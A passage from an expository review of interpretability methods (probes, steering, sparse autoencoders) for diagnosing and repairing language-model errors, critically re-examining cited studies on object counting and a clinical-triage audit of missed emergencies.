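In the last copy, steering towards the probe's reading corrected 174 of 271 errors, while steering in a random direction corrected 21. So the direction matters, and the model's own hidden states contained enough information to choose a useful one. A related run covered all 400 test prompts and steered only where the probe and the model disagreed. It corrected 66.8% of the errors and raised overall accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%. These figures imply that it also made about 9 of the 129 correct answers wrong.

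At step 8,000, steering towards the correct task fixed 80% of the errors, while steering towards the probe's reading fixed 19%. Steering at this layer could already correct most errors, so the main obstacle was probably that the probe often identified the wrong task. The saved data don't record which of the probe's readings were right, so Ravulapalli and Chadha leave the question open.

In the earlier study by Ravulapalli and colleagues, the same kind of steering raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 points. The gains ranged from less than one point to 43. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even steering towards the correct answer fixed only 18% of errors, so a better probe wouldn't have helped much at that layer. Ravulapalli and colleagues also cite a clinical study in which steering failed to correct a model's errors.

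### A repair for miscounted objects

In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) asked four vision-language models to count the objects in pictures containing one to nine. Probes on the language layers could usually recover the true count, even for models that often answered wrongly. The researchers then trained a detector to predict from the hidden states whether an answer was wrong. When it flagged an answer, they showed the model that answer, added "That's definitely wrong", and asked again.

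Asking again only when the detector raised an alarm improved accuracy by 5.3 points on average. The largest gain was for InternVL2-4B on pictures with mixed colours and shapes, where accuracy rose from 34.6% to 50.2%. Asking again about every picture did slightly better there (50.9%), so the detector wasn't responsible for that gain. The detector was more useful for the smaller InternVL2-1B: on the same pictures, asking again every time lowered accuracy from 26.5% to 23.5%, while asking only after an alarm raised it to 31.8%.

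The repair is weaker evidence than it seems for El-Shangiti and colleagues' interpretation that the models often encode the right count but give another answer. Telling a model that its answer is wrong rules out one of nine options, so random guessing among the other eight would be right 12.5% of the time. InternVL2-1B corrected about 8 to 17% of the errors that the detector caught in the four synthetic image sets, which is close to what guessing would achieve, so it may not have used an internal count at all. Qwen3-VL-8B corrected 25 to 61%, which is much better evidence that it had information beyond being told its answer was wrong.

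They also steered InternVL2-1B, and its accuracy on one set of pictures rose from about 27% to 46%. Steering in random directions didn't help. But the steering direction pointed from the model's answer to the true count, taken from the labels. The result shows that the layer can influence the answer. To show that the model's own count could have corrected the answer, they would have had to steer towards the count decoded by the probe.

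### Why a successful repair doesn't prove the diagnosis

As a check, Ravulapalli and colleagues added a direction in the last block that raises the correct word's logit and lowers that of the model's wrong answer. This corrected 99 to 100% of errors in all eight models. It would have done so whether the model had misencoded the fact, lost it or ignored it, because the researchers were in effect supplying the answer themselves.

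A successful edit doesn't show where the fault is either. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes edits to attention heads meant to make a model's answers more truthful and informative. The researchers picked 24 heads at random and searched for the best edit to each one separately. For five of them, editing that one head worked as well as editing the heads an earlier method had selected, although probes on those five were not especially accurate.

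Prompts have the same weakness. *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that highlighting the relevant part of an image improved the answers of several families of vision-language models, and concludes that the models encode the evidence but under-use it. But highlighting could also help a model that had encoded that part badly.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) models an edit as fixing some failures by removing their cause and others regardless of their cause. Suppose that restating the drug list corrects 120 of the 200 errors in the invented example. If the estimate of about 67 transmission failures is right, at least 53 of the corrected errors were failures of another kind.

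A better test is whether the repair works more often on errors with the diagnosis than on errors without it. Restating the drug list should correct most errors in which probes find apixaban at the drug's token but not at the answer position. If it corrects as large a share of the errors in which the decision layer already encodes the drug, the result doesn't favour a transmission failure. It also helps to include a matched control, such as restating that the patient takes cetirizine, which should have no such effect.

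A failed repair is no more conclusive. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied sign errors in mathematics and found that several layers wrote the sign along a shared direction. When an edit covered only some of those layers, the rest compensated. In one model, other layers opposed the error, and steering didn't affect them. So steering can fail even when researchers have correctly identified layers that contribute to the error.

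### Scoring the answers that were right

A test set that contains only errors can't reveal the harm a repair does. If a model's accuracy is $A$, and a repair corrects a share $r$ of the errors and breaks a share $b$ of the right answers, then accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-A)\,r - A\,b$$

The second term matters more when the model is more accurate. If the 200 errors came from 2,000 notes, the model answered the other 1,800 (90%) correctly. A repair that corrects half the errors gains 100 answers, but it lowers overall accuracy if it breaks more than 100 of the 1,800 correct ones, or about 5.6%. A repair can break more answers than it corrects even when the model is usually wrong. At step 8,000, steering Pythia-1.4B with the probe's readings lowered its overall accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%.

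Even a large net gain can hide a lot of damage. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, steered models that had to choose among calling a tool, asking for clarification, answering directly and declining. For Phi-3.5-mini, steering produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions, but it also acted on 93 decisions that were already right and made 52 of them wrong. Dividing those 52 by all the decisions that were already right would make the damage look smaller, because the steering didn't act on the rest. Steering in a random direction also produced a net gain of 14, so zero is too low a baseline.

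When the model has more than two options, a repair can replace one error with another, so the researcher should score the full answer and not just check that the original error is gone. On Qwen3-8B, Li and Li tried to correct 87 cases in which the model called a tool although it should have declined. Steering moved it away from the tool call in 52 of them, but only 38 reached the right action, and the other 14 became a different mistake. A repair for the apixaban errors could fail the same way by turning "ibuprofen" into "naproxen".

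The test set for the apixaban repair needs both patients for whom ibuprofen is right and patients on anticoagulants for whom the model already recommended paracetamol before the repair. The researcher should report the two groups separately because the harms differ. Recommending paracetamol to someone who could have taken ibuprofen may leave them with more knee pain, while newly recommending ibuprofen to someone on apixaban may cause a bleed.

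## A full audit: missed emergencies in clinical triage

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, ran many of these tests on one medical task. They asked two models to spot patients who needed urgent help. A probe detected many more of the dangerous cases than the models flagged in their replies, so the team tried to correct the missed cases by editing the models' internal states, with little success. They conclude that the models have near-perfect knowledge of the hazards but often don't act on it, which would be a decision failure. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) already lists the study as a documented case of this gap between knowledge and action.

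The test set has 400 short cases. A physician on the team wrote 200 of them, and the other 200 are real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Physicians labelled 144 of the 400 as hazards. The written hazards fall into 18 categories, from anaphylaxis to overdoses in children, and nine of them are drug interactions like the one in the apixaban case. Each model read a case and replied in free text, saying whether there was a hazard and what to do about it. A program then searched the reply for phrases such as "call 911" and counted a hazard as detected if it found any.

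Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct is an ordinary open-weight model. Steerling-8B is a concept-bottleneck model, which computes a score between 0 and 1 for each of 33,732 named medical concepts before producing its output. A researcher can overwrite these scores. Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%) and raised a false alarm on 40 of the 256 benign cases. A linear probe on Qwen's hidden states after layer 23 separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract 0.451 from 0.982 and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behavior.

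### Which misses were real

The prompt described the patient's message as shared by a care coordinator, so a natural reply would be "contact the patient's provider". The program's list contained "contact your provider" but not "contact the patient's provider". It also lacked "contact doctor", which the prompt gave as an example of an action. However, the program would count "no need to call 911" as a detection.

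Basu and colleagues noticed that the program missed advice in the third person and tried a refined version. It counted 105 of the 144 hazards as detected by Qwen (72.9%), leaving 39 misses. So at least 40 of the original 79 misses were replies that the refined version counts as detections. It may also count more false alarms, as it did for Steerling-8B, where they rose from 78 to 85.

Some of the remaining 39 may not be errors either. Of the 132 written hazards, 21 concern privacy and 16 concern patients not taking their prescriptions. A sensible reply to someone who wants a relative's records might contain no urgent medical advice. The models also generated only one baseline reply per case, choosing each word at random in proportion to its probability, so some misses may be due to chance.

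The answer format can have a similar effect. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) compared letter answers with free text in Gemma 3 4B, tracking three internal features linked to medical content. When a feature was active under both formats, its peak strength differed by at most 8.2%. A triage score can therefore change with little change in how strongly such features respond. Basu and colleagues avoided the letter format for this reason, but their keyword list created another scoring problem.

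### The 53-point gap

AUROC covers all possible cutoffs, whereas sensitivity is the share of hazards detected at one cutoff and ignores false alarms. A model that told everyone to call 911 would have 100% sensitivity, and the same subtraction would give a gap of about −2 points.

The probe's accuracy allows a fairer comparison. At layer 23 it was 96.25%, or 15 errors in 400 cases, so the probe detected between 129 (89.6%) and all 144 of the hazards, depending on how many of the errors were missed hazards. The table also gives balanced accuracy, which weights hazards and benign cases equally.

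| Comparison | Probe | Qwen's replies | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published (AUROC against sensitivity) | 0.982 | 45.1% | 53 |
| Sensitivity | 89.6–100% | 45.1% | 44–55 |
| Balanced accuracy | 94.8–97.1% | 64.8% | 30–32 |
| Sensitivity, refined program | 89.6–100% | 72.9% | 17–27 |

The published figure happens to fall within the range for sensitivity, so mixing the two scales did less harm than it could have. Changing the program that reads the replies matters more, because it removes about half of the gap. Basu and colleagues also report this reduction and calculate a remaining gap of 25 points, which they call substantial. Whether this is a gap between knowledge and action depends on what the probe learned.

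### What the probe could have learned

Hazards make up 66% of the physician's cases and 6% of the real messages. A classifier that recognised only the source, perhaps from the writing style, would therefore do well without detecting any danger. Suppose it gives every written case the same high score and every real message the same low one. AUROC is the share of hazard-benign pairs in which the hazard scores higher, with ties counting as half:

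| Hazard comes from | Benign case comes from | Number of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Real messages | 132 × 188 = 24,816 | Correct |
| Physician | Physician | 132 × 68 = 8,976 | Tie |
| Real messages | Real messages | 12 × 188 = 2,256 | Tie |
| Real messages | Physician | 12 × 68 = 816 | Wrong |

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{24{,}816 + \tfrac{1}{2}(8{,}976 + 2{,}256)}{36{,}864} \approx 0.83$$

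So 0.83 is a better baseline for the probe than 0.5. The obvious control is to score the probe within each source, but Basu and colleagues report results only for all 400 cases together, in both the main text and the appendix.

The reported totals still limit how poorly the probe could have done on the written cases. An AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe put about 678 of the 36,864 pairs in the wrong order. If all 678 were pairs of written cases, the AUROC among written cases would be $1 - 678/8{,}976$, or 0.92, and it can't be much lower than that. This bound is approximate because it treats the probe's scores as one ranking, although they came from five-fold cross-validation. Classifying cases by source alone would produce 80 errors, whereas the probe made 15, so it must have learned something that separates hazards from benign cases among the written ones.

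The totals are much weaker evidence about the probe's performance on the real messages. If all 678 pairs were among those messages, the AUROC there would be only 0.70. The probe could have missed all 12 real hazards and still made no more than 15 errors.

The wording of the written cases could explain much of the remaining success. After layer 0, probably the first of the 28 layers, the probe already had an AUROC of 0.964 and made 18 errors. It made 15 at layer 23, which the team chose for its highest AUROC. Basu and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all input tokens, and after one layer that average still mostly reflects which words appear. A linear probe could detect emergencies from phrases such as "swelling" and "can't breathe" even if the model had not inferred that the patient was in danger. A classifier trained on word counts would show how much of the probe's success wording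 alone can explain.

Drug interactions are a harder test because two drugs can be harmless separately but dangerous together. The probe's 15 errors could include all nine drug-interaction hazards.

The probe's results on the missed hazards do not establish a decision failure. With 15 errors in total, the probe must have classified at least 64 of the 79 misses as hazards (81%). But the physician wrote 70 of those 79 cases, so a classifier that recognised only the source would have flagged 89% of them. The team also trained the probe on the physicians' labels for both missed and detected hazards, so it could have learned to rely on cue words in cases that the model itself encoded incorrectly.

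### Whether the hazard reaches the reply

A probe on an average over all input tokens can't show whether the hazard reaches the answer position.

Basu and colleagues used the logit lens at the last token of the prompt to track six words, including "911", "emergency" and "ambulance", through the layers. In the missed cases, the words' average rank after the last layer was 16,370 out of 152,064 tokens. The words also ranked low in the 65 detected cases, averaging 13,380, and only one of those cases had any of the six in the top 100, even though Qwen went on to recommend urgent action in all 65. The low ranks in the missed cases are therefore weak evidence that information about the hazard didn't reach the last token. Ranks are presumably low in both groups because replies start with more general words, and "911" comes later if at all.

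The two groups did differ in a subtler way, with average ranks 1.39 standard deviations apart after layer 22. Basu and colleagues also found a direction at layer 23 that separated detected from missed hazards with an AUROC of 0.814, and they write that the model "knows that it knows". But they sorted the cases by what Qwen wrote, and Qwen computes its reply from these hidden states, so the states would almost inevitably differ between the groups, whatever they encode about the hazard.

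The direction's AUROC is also hard to interpret because the team seems to have calculated it on the same 144 hazards that defined the direction. The direction is the difference between the average states of the 65 detected and the 79 missed hazards. With randomly assigned labels, such a direction would still separate its own cases, by about

$$\sqrt{k\left(\tfrac{1}{65} + \tfrac{1}{79}\right)}$$

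standard deviations, where $k$ is the number of independent directions along which the states vary equally. The published separation is 0.97, which random labels would produce with $k$ at about 34. Qwen's hidden states contain 3,584 numbers, though they may vary mostly along a few directions, so some of the separation could be real. Repeating the calculation with shuffled labels would show how much.

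Such a figure can be misleading. In Liu's experiment, removing three directions from Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states reduced the accuracy of a classifier of medical errors from 51.4% to 25.8%. But accuracy changed by only 0.2 points when Liu fitted the directions on one part of the data and tested them on another.

Probing the last token directly would have been easy, and *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) did so with chains of arithmetic problems. It compared each correct chain with a matched version that contained a wrong earlier result. On the starting vectors, a probe at the last token had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as it should when that token is the same in every prompt. After one layer, the AUROC had risen by about 0.4. At the best layer, the probes for all five model variants detected the wrong result with an AUROC above 0.98, but they were close to chance at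 predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. Detecting a hazard is a separate task from predicting which hazards a model will miss, and a probe's score on one is weak evidence of how well it would do on the other.

### Four attempts at correction

The team tried to make the models recommend urgent action in the cases they had missed, and counted how many correct detections they lost in the process:

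| Intervention | Misses corrected | Detections lost | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
| Qwen, sparse-autoencoder features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| Qwen, steering at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | – |
| Qwen, steering at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | – |
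| Qwen, steering at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 corrected, 7 lost |
| Qwen, steering at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not run |

The Steerling-8B figures cover only the physician's cases. Strangely, the most successful setting switched the hazard concepts off, and switching off random concepts corrected even more misses. Basu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two (p = 0.84). They attribute the failure to the concepts contributing almost nothing to the output, since 99.92% of concept scores are below 0.01.

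Switching off some of the concepts reversed half of the correct detections, which is odd if the concepts contribute so little. Random sampling may explain this. After random concepts were switched off, the model flagged 31% of the hazards it had previously missed and 38% of those it had previously detected, so its earlier reply hardly predicted the new one. Over all 400 cases, the unedited model flagged 35% of hazards and 30% of benign cases, which is barely better than guessing. Many of its correct detections were probably luck, and any small change that caused the model to resample its reply would have lost them. Running the unedited model again with a different random seed would test this.

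A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of directions from a large dictionary, using relatively few at a time. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each corresponds to a recognisable concept. Basu and colleagues trained one with 16,384 features on Qwen's states after layer 14, and 3,695 of them responded differently to hazards and benign cases. Since most hazards came from the physician, some of these features may have responded to the physician's style. The team set the top 20 features to their average level in detected hazards, then to twice that level. Neither setting changed any outcome, and editing random features didn't either.

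They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, or that information bypassed the edited layer. Later layers can compensate, but they did so incompletely and unevenly in Rushing and Nanda's experiments, so exactly zero changes in every condition would be surprising. Nothing can bypass the edit if it covers every token position, because layer 15 receives only what layer 14 passes on. Replacing a hidden state with an autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction should also change a few replies by itself. The edit may have been far too weak, or the code may not have applied it. We can't tell which explanation is right because the experiment had no positive control, such as raising the strength until the replies changed.

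The choice of features could also be at fault. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models and found only a weak association (a rank correlation of about 0.30) between how interpretable an autoencoder was and how well it worked for steering. A feature that responds to hazards may have little influence on the recommendation.

The most promising results came from steering. Basu and colleagues call the layer 22 version activation patching, but it was also steering because they added a direction to the state. At strength 1, the two steering directions and the random one each corrected five to seven misses and lost the same number of detections. Much of this may be due to how the replies were generated rather than to steering. The baseline replies were sampled at random, whereas in the steered runs the model always chose the most likely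 word, and that difference alone would change some replies in both directions. The right baseline is an unsteered run that also picks the most likely word.

The direction seems to matter at higher strengths. At strength 5, steering at layer 23 produced a net gain of 10 detections, while a random direction corrected three misses and lost nine detections. At strength 10 the net gain rose to 15, but the team ran out of computing time for the random control. A random direction might well have done more harm than good there too, as it did at strength 5.

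The team tested the steering direction on the same 144 hazards they had used to calculate it. This probably inflates the result only a little, since each case contributes at most 1/65 of one average. They also used those cases to pick the best of five steering strengths. Fitting the direction and choosing the strength on half of the hazards, then testing on the other half, would remove both problems.

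A more serious problem is that the keyword program decided which hazards counted as detected, and the steering direction comes from that sorting. At least 40 of the 79 hazards counted as "missed" had replies that the refined program accepts, so the direction may partly encode the difference between "your doctor" and "the patient's doctor". Basu and colleagues argue that the program's limitations don't bias the estimated effect because they affect steered and unsteered replies equally. But all 19 corrections could be replies that already recommended urgent action before steering and afterwards did so in words on the list.

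The published comparison also leaves out what steering did to the benign cases. Before steering, Qwen classified 216 of them correctly. If steering turned more than 15 of these (7%) into false alarms, overall accuracy fell despite the net gain of 15 detections.

Liu ran a better-controlled version of this kind of experiment on medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. None of 29 steering settings reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 questions, and nine settings on Qwen2.5-7B changed it by between −0.9 and +0.8 points. The same code successfully steered a model's refusals, so a bug alone doesn't explain the null result. The result supports Basu and colleagues' practical conclusion that steering is an unreliable way to correct medical errors, but it gives weaker support to the idea that the model represents the correct answer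 and doesn't use it. Liu's probe was trained to recognise a pattern of failure rather than a fact about the patient, and it identified this type of error with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common type.

### The diagnosis

These data are not enough to classify Qwen's misses. A probe could tell the physician's hazards from benign cases using Qwen's averaged states, but that doesn't show that the model combined the clues into a judgement that the patient was in danger, so a representation failure remains possible. A transmission failure also remains possible, because no probe tested the last token. The steering results suggest that the hidden states at layers 22 and 23 can influence the replies. However, the direction that worked best separated detected from missed hazards, and its cosine with the direction that separated hazards from benign cases was only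 0.50. Its effect is therefore poor evidence about whether the replies depend on the hazard itself.

Basu and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including the keyword program, the small number of real hazards, the missing random control and the lack of a larger sparse autoencoder. They also say the gap may not appear in other models or tasks. They advise regulators to seek evidence that an interpretability tool helps people detect and correct errors before anyone relies on it for oversight. This advice doesn't depend on the diagnosis, and their results support it, since most of the misses remained after every intervention.

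They also suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that flags cases for a human to review. A monitor has to work on real messages, where the published totals are compatible with an AUROC of 0.70, but it doesn't need to show why the model failed. It should also beat a simple text classifier, which would take less compute to run. Liu tested a probe that predicts whether a medical answer is correct. It scored 0.716 on held-out data from the original set but 0.610 on a separate test set.

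Several further tests would narrow down the diagnosis:

1. Physicians who don't know which run a reply came from should judge the replies, with perhaps 20 replies per case. This would show which hazards Qwen consistently misses.
2. The physician's cases should have matched benign versions that differ in one detail, such as a rash with and without swollen lips. A probe trained on some hazard categories and tested on the others, as Goel and colleagues did with types of arithmetic error, would have to recognise more than a few telltale words. If it reads a missed hazard as benign, a representation failure becomes more likely.
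3. The same probe should be trained and tested just before the recommendation, which may come dozens of words into the reply. If the hazard is readable in the patient's message but not there, a transmission failure becomes more likely.
4. Patching that position from the benign version into the hazardous one would show whether the hazard affects the recommendation. If it is readable there but the patch doesn't change how often Qwen recommends urgent action, and a positive control works, the misses are probably decision failures.

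This would take more cases than the study had. With only 39 misses, an estimate that half of them are decision failures would be uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way.
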